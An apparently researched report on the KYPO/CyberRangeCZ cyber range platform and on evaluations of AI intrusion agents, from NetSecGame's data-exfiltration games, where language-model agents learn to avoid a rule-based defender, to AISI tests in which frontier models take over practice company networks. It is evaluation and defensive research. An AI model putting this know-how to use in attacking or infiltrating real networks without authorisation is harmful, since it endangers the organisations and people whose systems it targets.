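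The criticism that KYPO is complex is still fair, and its own team has made it too. In *How we migrated from Ansible docker compose to Helm Kubernetes*, tom_sapak (2022) counted ten small services and up to eight supporting ones, and called deployment a complex task. The team moved to Kubernetes to try to simplify deployment.

KYPO lite installs the platform on one computer. According to a KYPO CRP manual for training designers, this takes four commands and 40 minutes and requires no specialist knowledge. The computer should have 48 GB of memory, eight virtual processors and 250 GB of disk, though Masaryk University gives four processors as the minimum for basic functions. The university's home page lists a third as much memory for a trial, so a newcomer who buys hardware to match those figures may be unable to use KYPO lite. The computer can also be rented, and the manual includes sample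 code for Google's cloud.

The installer hides the complexity, but all the services are still there, and somebody has to understand OpenStack to repair one that fails. Masaryk University recommends KYPO lite for evaluation and writing new trainings, but advises against it for regular use. A research group could use it to write a sandbox definition and debug an agent on a single sandbox, then move the same files to a full installation for the measured runs.

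## Open-source release, EU projects and the successor platform, 2020 to 2026

Masaryk University released KYPO as open-source software on 12 November 2020 through CONCORDIA, an EU research project with more than 50 partners from universities, industry and government. CONCORDIA (2020) announced that the code was on GitLab under the MIT licence. Research groups can therefore install KYPO on their own servers.

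Masaryk University was a partner in CONCORDIA. In its anniversary account, the university thanks CONCORDIA for making the release possible but does not explain what the project paid for. Czech money certainly contributed, since Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that a grant from the Interior Ministry's security research programme supported the work.

*Tým z MU přetváří svět kyberbezpečnosti* (Tesař, 2021), an article in the university's magazine, reports that commercial suppliers usually charged millions of crowns for comparable software. Jakub Čegan, who led the project, told the magazine that the public had paid for KYPO, so everyone should benefit from it, including people abroad. Another reason for releasing it freely was the shortage of trained staff. Tesař cites an estimate of 3.5 million cybersecurity jobs to fill worldwide in 2021. A free cyber range removes only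 part of the cost of training people for these jobs, because someone still has to buy the servers, maintain the cloud and write the exercises.

### What the MIT licence allows

The MIT licence lets anyone run, copy, change, publish and sell KYPO, alone or as part of another product, as long as every copy includes the original copyright notice and the licence text. A company may therefore sell an improved version without releasing its source code. Under the GNU General Public License, anyone who distributed a changed version would have to provide its source code.

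The licence excludes any warranty, so an operator whose sandbox fails to contain an attack would have little chance of holding the university responsible. The licence also does not cover other companies' software inside a sandbox. KYPO CRP gained support for Windows machines in May 2021, as Masaryk University's *New release of KYPO CRP brings support for Windows machines* (2021) announced, but operators have to get their Windows licences from Microsoft.

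Čegan hoped outsiders would contribute, but he wanted his team to stay in overall charge because it had plenty of ideas for the platform. The licence did not give the team control over other people's versions. The team could offer its experience, and in the KYPO CRP documentation it invites organisations to ask for help choosing an OpenStack cluster and installing the platform.

### Training sessions but not team exercises

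The released software differed from the Cyber Czech system. On its page for CONCORDIA, Masaryk University wrote that the platform focused on educating students and training professionals, and that support for cyber defence exercises could follow if enough users were interested. The same page lists such exercises among the university's services. Both statements can be true, since the university's staff could run an exercise for a customer even if the platform lacked some of the necessary features.

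KYPO CRP could build a large shared network, but it was designed for trainees who work alone. An organisation that downloaded it to hold its own Cyber Czech would also have needed the scenario and other programs to monitor services and record the Red team's penalties. The university held an exercise for the electricity company ČEZ on KYPO CRP, which shows that experienced organisers could supply what was missing.

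The omission matters little for trials of a single AI intrusion agent, but it would matter more to researchers who wanted to run an attacking agent against a defending one in the same network.

CONCORDIA considered content, by which it meant exercises and trainings, the most important part of a cyber range. In its longer announcement, it noted that content takes considerable time to develop, which was a reason to use open file formats so that organisations could exchange it. With the software, the university released an example training called Junior Hacker, which runs both in KYPO CRP and on a laptop.

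### The Innovation Radar prize

KYPO CRP won the Disruptive Technologies category of the European Commission's Innovation Radar competition on 21 October 2021. The Innovation Radar looks for promising results from EU-funded research. CONCORDIA's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform is the European Commission’s Innovation Radar Prize Winner* reports that 12 finalists presented online to a jury, explaining the problem they were solving and their plans for further development.

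Tesař writes that the jury considered more than 2,000 innovations. According to CONCORDIA, more than 2,000 innovators could apply, so the figure is probably the number of eligible projects, not entries. Čegan thought the jury liked the open-source release. He had entered to make the platform more visible, and the prize probably helped, but a jury that hears a presentation does not test how well the software works or check how many organisations use it.

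### Partnerships and documented use in EU projects

CONCORDIA was one of four pilot projects that the EU funded to prepare a network of cybersecurity research centres. Masaryk University was also a partner in another, CyberSec4Europe. On a page about its European work, the university mentions the two projects together and then describes the KYPO release as its significant contribution, but both release announcements name only CONCORDIA. This is too little evidence to count CyberSec4Europe as a user of KYPO.

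The CONCORDIA project made KYPO CRP available to all its partners so that they could write and run their own trainings, but even there, the platform's use is harder to document than its availability. The clearest recorded use is the partners' visit to a Cyber Czech exercise on the platform.

The four pilots also had a joint group on cyber ranges. Virág, Čegan and colleagues write in *The Current Sota And Future Of European Cyber Range Ecosystem* that the group was meant to coordinate the pilots' work on ranges and bring together infrastructure and content providers. CONCORDIA used the group to promote its open formats. This coordination did not require anyone to install KYPO.

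By 2023 the university had joined two more projects, according to its anniversary account. REWIRE was to create training for the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, which describes typical cybersecurity jobs and the skills they require. Masaryk University's page *Mgr. Ing. Jakub Čegan* lists a 2023 paper on how REWIRE selected its courses. CHESS connects Estonia with South Moravia, the region around Brno, and the university joined it to exchange knowledge and training. Either project could well have used KYPO for training, but the anniversary account gives no sessions or participant numbers.

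The later projects are more practical. Technology Centre Prague's *Cybersecurity Innovation Hub* describes a project that offers testing and training to small companies and public bodies, with money from the EU's Digital Europe programme and the Czech National Recovery Plan. Masaryk University was one of its nine partners.

Technology Centre Prague's *Cybersecurity Innovation Hub II* describes the continuation, which runs from May 2026 to April 2029, and lists CyberRangeCZ as part of the infrastructure the partners rely on. That is a stronger link than shared membership of a consortium, but it is still a plan for a project that began only this year. Masaryk University is not among the second project's seven partners.

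### Who installed it

Between 2019 and 2021, about 380 people used KYPO CRP or Cyber Sandbox Creator, the university's tool for building sandboxes on a laptop, in 31 training sessions, according to Vykopal and colleagues. They included university students, professionals and high school students who took part in a competition.

The total averages about 12 students per session, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's mention of classes of up to 200 on students' own computers. If the total includes one class of 200, the other 30 sessions averaged six students, fewer than the paper's usual minimum of 10. The count may omit the largest classes, or some sessions may have been very small.

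Instructors in several other European countries also held sessions without in-person help from Brno. They used Cyber Sandbox Creator, so their sessions are evidence that the text definitions work well elsewhere, but not that other universities were running the full platform.

Vykopal and colleagues name three installations of the full platform: their own, one at Brno University of Technology and one at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). They call all three successful but do not describe how the other two organisations used theirs. Brno University of Technology also has its own training platform, the BUTCA Cyber Arena, so it may have wanted KYPO mainly for research or comparison.

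The bachelor's thesis *Bezpečnostní cvičení na platformě OpenStack*, from the same university, documents one installation in more detail. The student compared ways of installing OpenStack, chose one that suited KYPO, set it up on a virtual machine and got a training scenario working. This was probably not the installation that Vykopal and colleagues counted, since theirs ran in a private cloud. In Belgium, Cylab worked with KYPO in 2023 and was still testing it in November 2025.

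Other names in the university's publicity are weaker evidence that outside organisations installed the platform. Tesař says the team had shared its knowledge with the energy companies E.ON and ČEPS and with representatives of the US armed forces, but they may have trained in Brno without installing it. By April 2023 the university had counted one doctoral, 39 master's and 56 bachelor's theses connected with KYPO, which suggests that its own students were among the platform's most important users and developers.

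In February 2025 the European Cyber Security Organisation, an industry association, still listed KYPO as an open-source cyber range. Its *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025) describes KYPO as very focused on education and credits it with removing the high cost of most ranges. The list also includes open-source alternatives such as Vigrid and the University of Genoa's CRACK. In a competition run by the telecommunications company Orange, Vigrid gives each of the hundreds of teams its own network.

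The number of KYPO installations is unknown. KYPO is open source, so it has no customer list, and organisations that install it successfully have little reason to tell the developers. The documented cases suggest that its users are a small group of universities and defence laboratories, mostly in Europe, with much of the activity still in Brno.

### Linking one range to another

Matteo Snellings's 2023 master's thesis, *Automation of Cyber Range Federation Using KYPO CRP*, shows what an outside user could add to the platform. It covers federation, which means connecting cyber ranges so that people in one can reach machines in another. Snellings, who worked with Cylab, gives the examples of a simulated satellite and medical records that have to stay where they are. A hospital exercise in Brussels could use the records without copying them.

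Snellings connected the two ranges through an encrypted VPN tunnel. Sending traffic straight from a router in one range to a router in the other would have been simplest, but anyone on the route between them could have read it. He chose the open-source program OpenVPN because it is fairly easy to install and works with network address translation (NAT). NAT lets many machines share one outside address, but it usually prevents outside computers from starting a connection to them. A KYPO sandbox can be behind several layers of NAT, and a VPN client inside the sandbox avoids the problem by starting the connection itself.

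Snellings installed KYPO lite, the single-computer version, on a desktop with a six-core processor and 48 GB of memory. He first set up the VPN tunnel by hand and then automated the steps. His results cover three arrangements: the server on a separate virtual machine with the client in KYPO, the reverse, and both ends inside KYPO. The thesis includes routing tables recorded after a client and a server had started in KYPO, which indicates that either end of the tunnel can run there.

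This is a useful small-scale demonstration. Two organisations that link their ranges over the internet would also have to agree on addresses, open their firewalls and deal with delays that change from hour to hour. They would need to trust each other, because an attacker who broke out of the exercise in one range could use the tunnel to reach the other.

The installation was harder than it looks from the university's short instructions. The setup script could stop near the end with a network timeout. Snellings got around this by removing the last commands from the script and typing them in afterwards. When the computer restarted, all the virtual machines in the cloud stayed off until the user entered another command. These problems could easily stop a teacher who had never used OpenStack, though not a cybersecurity student.

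CONCORDIA had deliberately chosen to exchange content between ranges rather than connect them closely, while ECHO, another of the four pilot projects, developed a portal that could spread one scenario across several connected ranges. A link is necessary when a machine cannot be moved. If the whole network is virtual, it is simpler for each organisation to build its own copy from the same text files, and the copies do not depend on a connection between them.

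### The plans of 2023

In its anniversary account of April 2023, Masaryk University said it was looking into a foundation that would govern KYPO CRP's growth, pay for its development and negotiate with high-level institutions. The developers hoped that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the ECCC, the EU's centre for cybersecurity research and investment, would then adopt the platform.

They also wanted a marketplace inside the platform where users could download scenarios and parts of scenarios for free. A selected group of administrators would manage it, and automatic checks would test the contents before users downloaded them. These checks would have helped with sandbox definitions that stop working when an old package disappears from a server.

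A third plan was to support commercial clouds, starting with Amazon Web Services (AWS), because the university recognised that some companies would not want to use OpenStack. The university also introduced CyberRangecz, then the name of a training space and a set of services that ran on KYPO CRP.

The AWS plan and the new name survived. The European foundation that the developers had in mind does not seem to have been set up, and its intended role has partly gone to CyberSecurity Hub, a narrower body that already existed and belongs to three Czech universities. Masaryk University, Brno University of Technology and the Czech Technical University signed the hub's founding deed on 18 November 2020, six days after the KYPO release, according to Brno University of Technology's *Masaryk University, together with CTU and BUT, established a new institute* (2020). #brnoregion's *Cybersecurity*, a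 page that promotes the region's industry, lists the KYPO laboratory and cyber range among the infrastructure the hub builds.

A shared collection of scenarios exists in some form, but there may be no curated marketplace. Ulysseus, a European alliance of universities, advertises ready-made scenarios and a growing collection of open ones in its invitation to the *Workshop on Open Cyber Range Platform by CyberRangeCZ*. The invitation gives no number and does not mention whether users can get the scenarios from within the platform.

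### OpenTofu and Amazon's cloud

Masaryk University recorded further changes to KYPO CRP after the release. The table lists some that affect the people who run an installation.

| Version | Date | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 21.04 | May 2021 | Windows machines, and a choice of screen-access methods that made commercial OpenStack clouds usable |
| 22.12 | December 2022 | A way to restart the first stage of a failed build, and an automatic check that logging works |
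| 23.04 | April 2023 | A new module for detecting cheating |
| 23.12 | December 2023 | Monitoring of sandboxes and their networks |
| 24.06 | June 2024 | OpenTofu in place of Terraform, several GitLab servers, and security fixes for the trainee role |
| 24.08 | September 2024 | A check for invalid images, and connection settings for inspecting failed sandboxes |

The only reason given for the change to OpenTofu is "due to licensing". In August 2023 HashiCorp moved new versions of its program Terraform from an open-source licence to the Business Source License, which forbids using them in products that compete with HashiCorp's own. Other developers copied the last open-source version and continued developing it as OpenTofu.

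The developers wanted KYPO CRP and all its dependencies to be open source. Most universities could have kept using Terraform under the new terms, but a company that sold access to a cyber range might have had to ask a lawyer whether it competed with HashiCorp. Switching to OpenTofu removed that doubt and took little work, because the two programs were still very similar. Instructors did not have to rewrite their sandbox definitions, since the platform itself produces the files for OpenTofu.

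Support for AWS took more work. The first KYPO platform had a replaceable cloud driver, but Paluba's master's thesis, *Cloud driver development for KYPO CRP* (2024), found that by 2024 the platform's requirements were strictly tied to OpenStack. Paluba compared commercial clouds, chose AWS as the best candidate and moved the platform to it. The task was to write a service that could create and manage sandboxes on AWS while OpenStack remained available. Čegan supervised the thesis, which Paluba successfully defended on 20 June 2024.

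An organisation that uses AWS does not need its own servers or an OpenStack specialist. It pays for each machine by the hour or second, which suits a class that meets once a term but could become expensive for an experiment with thousands of runs.

Amazon's virtual networks also differ from OpenStack's in that they do not carry ordinary broadcast messages, which a machine sends to every other machine on its local network. Some attacks rely on these messages, for example to impersonate a router. A training that includes such an attack might work in OpenStack and fail in AWS, even though both sandboxes were built from the same files. Researchers comparing agents would therefore need to do all their runs on one kind of cloud, or at least report which one they used.

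### CyberRangeCZ Platform

Masaryk University does not say when active development of KYPO CRP ended, but the latest release it lists is version 24.08, from September 2024. The developers then continued their work under the name CyberRangeCZ, which they now used for the software as well as the services.

Work on the successor had begun by about 24 March 2025, probably in the preceding months. Its Python packages have names beginning with "crczp", and StableBuild's *crczp-openstack-lib*, a record of packages removed from the public Python index, lists an early version, 0.1.1, as deleted around that date.

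The successor supports OpenStack and AWS through separate drivers. CyberRangeCZ's OpenStack driver is at version 1.0.4 and its AWS driver is at 1.0.3, but these numbers do not identify a release of the whole platform. The AWS driver follows an interface common to the platform's clouds and sends its requests through Boto3, Amazon's Python library. It probably builds on Paluba's work, given the similar purpose and the same project leader.

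Some of the old code is still visible. For example, the description of the OpenStack driver mentions functions for handling Heat stacks, although KYPO had stopped using Heat years earlier. The developers evidently renamed and extended the platform rather than starting again, which is reassuring for anyone with existing KYPO definitions.

Čegan leads CyberRangeCZ, according to Ulysseus, and spoke at its workshop for the University of Montenegro. The copyright notices in the code name Masaryk University and CyberSecurity Hub. Together with the hub's role in the EU projects, this suggests that responsibility has moved at least partly from the university to the hub, although the university helped found the hub and still owns part of the code.

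The platform's funding is less clear. #brnoregion reports that the hub's services are free to clients because the Digital Europe programme and the National Recovery Plan pay for them. A grant for training small companies may cover some programming, but it does not guarantee that anyone will fix security flaws in the platform after the grant ends. The second hub project gives CyberRangeCZ a role until April 2029. A research group that plans to use the platform beyond then should keep its own copies of the code and be prepared to maintain them.

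### CyberGoatz

The company Chainscore Labs has made a fork, or separately developed copy, of the CyberRangeCZ component that directs Terraform or OpenTofu when the platform builds a sandbox. The fork, *cybergoatz-terraform-client*, apparently dates from 2026 and adds support for Microsoft's Azure cloud alongside OpenStack and AWS.

The fork still uses CyberRangeCZ's drivers for OpenStack and AWS, and only the Azure driver has a CyberGoatz name. Programs can load the fork under the same internal name as the original, `crczp.terraform_driver`, so an operator can replace one with the other without rewriting the programs that use it. Installing both in the same Python environment would probably cause conflicts.

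Chainscore Labs credits Masaryk University and CyberSecurity Hub and has kept their copyright and licence notices, as the MIT licence requires. It did not need permission to change the software, rename it or publish the result, and it has no duty to offer the Azure support to CyberRangeCZ. The developers in Brno can still copy the code from the published package if Chainscore Labs has released its additions under the same terms.

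The package is at version 1.0.0, and its description mentions no training or experiment on Azure. Still, a company outside the original group understood the code well enough to extend it. With the fork, "compatible with CyberRangeCZ" may soon refer to several slightly different programs, so researchers who publish results would have to name the exact package and version as well as the sandbox definition.

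## AI-Dojo and Masaryk University's research on attack agents, 2022 to 2026

Some of KYPO's researchers joined AI-Dojo, a project to build a testbed for AI agents. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with funding from the Interior Ministry's security research programme, according to *AI-Dojo*, Masaryk University's official project record. The university's partner was the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU). The two universities wanted a place where attacking and defending agents could face each other, with or without human players, and where researchers could study how criminals might use AI to attack an organisation's network.

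Researchers at Masaryk University wrote CYST, which simulates computer networks and attacks on them. CTU's Stratosphere Laboratory developed NetSecGame, a training environment that uses CYST and turns an attack into a game with moves and points. AI-Dojo also has an emulated environment, where the attacks run against real software.

### Why the agents began in simulation

When the project started, most researchers in this field trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number as a reward or penalty, and gradually comes to prefer actions that lead to higher totals. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. After every move, the agent updates one entry:

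Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, and s′ the situation that follows. The "max" term is the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. The number α sets how quickly estimates change, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose an action has a reward of −1 and leads to a situation whose highest estimate is 50. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, an estimate of 0 rises to 0.1 × (−1 + 45) = 4.4. A successful break-in therefore gradually raises the table's estimates for the actions that led to it, working back from the last one.

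Training an agent by trial and error takes hundreds of thousands of episodes, according to *Hackphyr* (Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, 2024), where an episode is one game from start to finish. The paper adds that an agent trained on one network will not work on a slightly different one without retraining. One Q-learning agent tested in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) had trained for 331,000 episodes. If each episode had needed a fresh sandbox that took ten minutes to build, building them would have taken more than six years, or about 11 weeks with thirty sandboxes at a time. A simulator avoids this delay because it resets a network by restoring some values in memory.

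The drawback is that a host is only a data structure. In NetSecGame, it consists of an address, a list of services, some items of data and a record of whether the attacker controls it. The agent breaks in by naming the host and the service, which always worked in the *Hackphyr* experiments. It did not have to find an exploit, adapt it or type it correctly.

In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a small language model issued real commands. The paper identifies three kinds of failure that do not appear in a simulator: unsupported tool options, programs that pause for input, and malformed commands. KYPO trainees had made similar mistakes when they ran nmap without a target.

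Another CTU group had addressed the same problem a few years earlier. In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) described a "reality gap" in simulators and poor scalability in emulators. They also objected that researchers often tested agents on the same networks used to train them. Their framework trains an agent in simulation and can then run it on virtual machines, which is a sensible compromise as long as the simulated actions correspond closely enough to real ones.

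### CYST and its competitors

The Masaryk group argued for a better simulator at a workshop in 2023. In *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents*, Drašar, Ruman and colleagues wrote that researchers usually built a simulator to test a particular learning method and invented the network model along the way. As a result, others could compare simulators only superficially, and the simplifications made it hard to move a trained agent to a real network.

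As remedies, they proposed that a simulator should support several agents at once, let actions have side effects, handle timing properly and work with emulation. Each simulated action should also have a real equivalent, so that an agent that has learned when to scan a network can later run an actual scanning program.

In CYST, actions travel through the network as messages, and the services that receive them determine the response. CYST can also convert the messages into records of network traffic and pass them to a real intrusion detection program, so the developers don't have to write a simulated one.

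Drašar and colleagues compared CYST with three other simulators. In Yawning Titan, the only attribute of a host is whether an attacker has compromised it, which is too simple for developing a full agent. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim is more detailed and focuses on how attackers spread after the first break-in. CybORG, which the CAGE Challenge competitions use, came closest to CYST.

| | CybORG | CYST |
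|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Operating systems, processes, files and permissions | Services with their own data and rules |
| Logins | Accounts and groups on each device | Accounts for each service, including multi-factor login |
| Timing | Agents act in sequence | Agents can act at the same time |
| Rewards and view of the network | Supplied by the simulator | Left to the agent |
| Example task in the paper | Defend three subnetworks | Attack through four subnetworks in seven phases |

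The paper rates six properties of each simulator on how concrete and complete they are. CybORG and CYST differ only on the description of the attacker. CYST gets the top rating there, but according to a footnote, this depends on what users add to it. The comparison is therefore closer to a tie than CYST's longer list of strengths suggests. The researchers were also judging their own simulator, CYST. They left out CybORG's emulated side because the chosen competition did not support it. They conceded that both systems needed considerable work before anyone could use them to train agents for real networks.

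CYST deliberately supplies no rewards. An intruder in a real network gets no report on how well the attack is going, so an agent that relies on such information in training will have to work without it later. This leaves more work for whoever writes the agent, but in AI-Dojo, NetSecGame does much of it. AI-Dojo's *Architecture* describes a coordinator that translates the agent's actions, tracks what the agent has discovered and calculates its rewards. The agents that come with AI-Dojo therefore receive some of the help that CYST was designed not to provide.

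### A game with five actions

An attacker in NetSecGame can scan a network, look for services on a host, exploit a service, search a host for data, and copy data to another host. In a small example from the documentation, Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame*, the attacker already controls one computer inside an organisation and a server on the internet, and has 25 moves to copy a particular item from a file server to the server outside. The attacker gains 100 points for success, and loses one point for every move and ten for a failed action.

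The network in the 2026 study has 11 hosts, 13 services and five items of data. Lukáš and colleagues calculate that these allow 1,034 actions, counting every combination of source, target and object. That is far fewer than the number of commands a person could type on a single Linux machine. An agent could still be in about 7.8 × 10¹⁷ situations, too many for a table with a row for each.

NetSecGame also has a built-in defender, a set of statistical rules that check for repetition, such as several scans in a row. In earlier versions, the defender ended the game if it detected the attacker. An agent can learn to avoid detection by varying its actions, but this would not necessarily hide the agent from a real security team.

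### Language models overtake trained agents

The first results with language models are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2024 conference paper *Out of the Cage*, Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo a text description of the game and let them choose the moves. The best design was ReAct, which first prompts the model to reason about the situation and then prompts it for an action.

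In the smaller of two scenarios, with no defender and a limit of 60 moves, GPT-4 with ReAct won all 30 games. GPT-3.5-turbo won a third of its games and kept repeating itself. Eight human experts needed 17.7 moves on average there. GPT-4's average score of 83.1 corresponds to about 17 moves, so it played roughly as efficiently as the experts.

Adding a defender sharply reduced GPT-4's win rate, to 80 per cent in the small scenario and 50 per cent in the larger one, where a Q-learning agent trained for 50,000 episodes did better. With 30 games, the standard error on a rate of 50 per cent is about nine percentage points, so these figures are rough. The scenarios were also fairly forgiving. An agent that chose at random but never repeated a move could win the small one if it had enough moves.

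GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers, and Rigaki and colleagues had three objections to such models: they cost money, a company may not want to send them details of its network, and their owners can change them without notice. The last is a serious problem for repeated trials, because a later run may use a different model under the same name. *Hackphyr* therefore used examples from the game to further train Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters that fits on one graphics card. The original Zephyr had behaved erratically, but the Stratosphere Laboratory's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025) reports that the retrained model had a win rate of 94 per cent in simpler scenarios without a defender.

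In a narrower study from March 2026, Lukáš and colleagues tested the effect of changing only a network's IP addresses. They made six copies of the same company network, each with different addresses. The agents that needed training practised on five copies, and all the agents then played on the sixth, with a limit of 100 moves and no defender.

| Agent | How it works | Training episodes | Wins on the sixth copy |
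|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | An open language model reasons, then chooses | None | 95% |
| Conceptual Q-learning | Replaces addresses with roles, such as "host with port 22 open" | 331,000 | 66% |
| LLM-BERT | A language model analyses the situation and smaller models choose | Trained on records of the ReAct agent | 52% |
| MAML | A neural network that adapts on the new copy before the test | 100,000 | 40% |
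| Random | Picks any valid action | None | 6% |
| DQN, two versions | A neural network that scores actions by 12 features | 5,000 | 2–3% |
| Reptile | A simpler relative of MAML | 100,000 | 3% |
| DDQN | A neural network that reads the situation as text | Until its learning levelled off | 0% |

DDQN is the most striking case because it had won every game on the five training copies. It had apparently learned to attack particular addresses rather than a target such as the database server. Anyone who trains and tests an agent on the same network could easily mistake this for skill.

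The DQN agents are weaker evidence about addresses because they had not learned the task very well. They won only 25 to 35 per cent of games even when they trained and played on the same copy. The competing agents also had different advantages. MAML had 150 practice episodes on the sixth copy, the conceptual agent had rules from its designers that excluded pointless moves, and the language model had already been trained on a large amount of text.

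The ReAct agent won 250 of 263 games. In 12 of the 13 losses, it kept proposing invalid actions until it reached a limit. The paper gives its win rate as 95 ± 22 per cent. Any agent that wins 95 per cent of its games has a spread of about 22 points, because each result is either 0 or 100, so the spread does not support the paper's suggestion that it may indicate sensitivity to chance. The standard error of the win rate is only about 1.3 points.

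These results weaken the original case for simulation. Training an agent over 331,000 games requires a simulator, but an agent that is already trained needs only enough games to measure its performance. At ten minutes per sandbox, building 263 fresh sandboxes one after another would take about 44 hours, and less in parallel. The simulator's speed also matters less when the agent is a language model that takes time to choose each move. An open model already wins 95 per cent of games, so this scenario leaves little room to distinguish between stronger agents.

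### Containers for the emulated side

All the win rates above come from simulation. AI-Dojo's designers intended agents to move on to an emulated network. According to AI-Dojo's *Components*, a program called dr-emu builds this network from Docker containers, as a lighter alternative to full virtual machines.

A container normally runs a single service, so an intruder who gets into it finds little else to attack. Another component, Custom Image Forge, combines several services with a shared disk in one image, so an attacker can enter through one program and then exploit a second one in the same container. A program called Cryton plans and runs the multi-step attacks with existing hacking tools.

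The agent therefore still chooses from a list of actions, and Cryton works out the commands. This makes it easy to switch an agent between simulation and emulation. But because the agent never writes a command, many of the errors described in *Tiny Enough to Break In* stay hidden even in emulation.

Old vulnerable software was a problem here as well, since usable images of it gradually disappear from the internet. AI-Dojo addresses this with Firehole, a proxy that reads requests to a service. When Firehole recognises an exploit in a request, it imitates the exploit's effect, whatever version of the service is running. The vulnerability therefore remains available as long as Firehole has a rule describing it. But an attack that would work against the vulnerable software would probably fail if Firehole had no rule for it, so this part of the emulated network behaves much like a simulation.

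NetSecGame also has a mode that carries out its actions on the network of the computer it runs on. This lets the game include real hosts without Docker, though an operator would want to use it only on an isolated network.

For examining a run, AI-Dojo's *Analysis* lists plain data files, a database, and a viewer that replays a simulated attack message by message. NetSecGame can save each agent's sequence of actions and plot how often it used each one. Lukáš and colleagues used such plots to look for the point in a game where an agent began to behave differently on the new addresses than on the old ones. Emulated runs give less insight into what happened inside the network, and users see them through Cryton's own display. According to the guide, the analysis tools are still prototypes and may not start correctly.

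### No published run on KYPO

AI-Dojo does not appear to use KYPO. *Developing autonomous cybersecurity agents with the AI-Dojo platform* (Drašar, Boháček and colleagues, 2025), a guide released in the project's last year, does not include KYPO or OpenStack in its lists of components and installation steps. AI-Dojo's *Quick start* requires only Docker, two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, a twelfth of the amount recommended for KYPO lite, although a large emulated network would presumably need more.

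The two systems also define networks in different formats. NetSecGame takes its networks from CYST configurations and adds a YAML file with the agents' goals, starting positions and rewards. KYPO's topology definition is also YAML but has no field for an agent's goal. The guide mentions no converter between the two, so anyone who wanted the same network in both systems would have to describe it twice.

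AI-Dojo probably used Docker containers instead of KYPO because they start quickly and run on an ordinary computer, which suited a project built around large numbers of short games. The reason cannot have been ignorance of KYPO, since Čeleda, Vykopal and Švábenský, who are on AI-Dojo's staff list, had all published research on it. *Prostředí pro výzkum a testování umělé inteligence v kyberbezpečnosti* (Drašar, Rája and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-Dojo as a set of parts that users can replace almost individually, so a KYPO sandbox could in principle take the place of the Docker network.

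No one seems to have published a run of an AI intrusion agent on KYPO or the CyberRangeCZ Platform, even though government institutes and companies now test such agents on emulated networks elsewhere. Someone may have tried it privately or in a student thesis. It is unclear whether the prototype behind Masaryk University's AICA Challenge I used any part of KYPO. The closest documented precedent is the 2016 honeypot experiment, but its programs were defenders that followed formulas the researchers had written in advance.

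## How others test AI intrusion agents in cyber ranges, 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to take over one of AISI's practice company networks from start to finish. The network is called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test, which has the same basic parts as most others of its kind.

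AISI gives the model access to the network at the outset, so the test does not cover the first break-in from the internet. The goal is to take control of the whole network. The designers divided this task into 32 steps, which serve as milestones, and estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs, and each run needs a clean copy of the network.

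Milestones show how far an agent got in a failed run. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never took over the network. If AISI had counted only complete takeovers, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not get past the first machine.

The token budget also affects the results, because models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A failure therefore means only that the model did not finish within that limit. AISI gave several older models 10 or 15 runs with 10 million tokens but only five with the full 100 million, presumably to save money.

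### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. AISI pointed out that the result gave little information about the model's skill with industrial systems. Any long attack chain has this weakness, because a model that gets stuck at an early step is never tested on the later ones. Designers could avoid the problem by starting some runs partway through the chain.

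In May, AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview from later in the model's development. It solved The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten.

The improvement from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of real progress. Two equally good checkpoints with nine successes in 20 runs between them would, by chance, show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes real progress more likely, since no model had solved that range before. Both checkpoints had the same public name, so the name alone does not show which one was tested.

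Neither range had human or automated defenders trying to stop the intruder. The models were also not penalized for setting off alarms, so they could scan and guess noisily. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

In the earlier ranges, the designers had planted a chain of weaknesses that led to the goal, so a model only had to find them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the next range, Zero Energy, as a company network with no intentional way in and a design that had been through a security review. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

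Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they did so in every completed run, without human help.

| Reported | Model | Range | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
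| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | No solution |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

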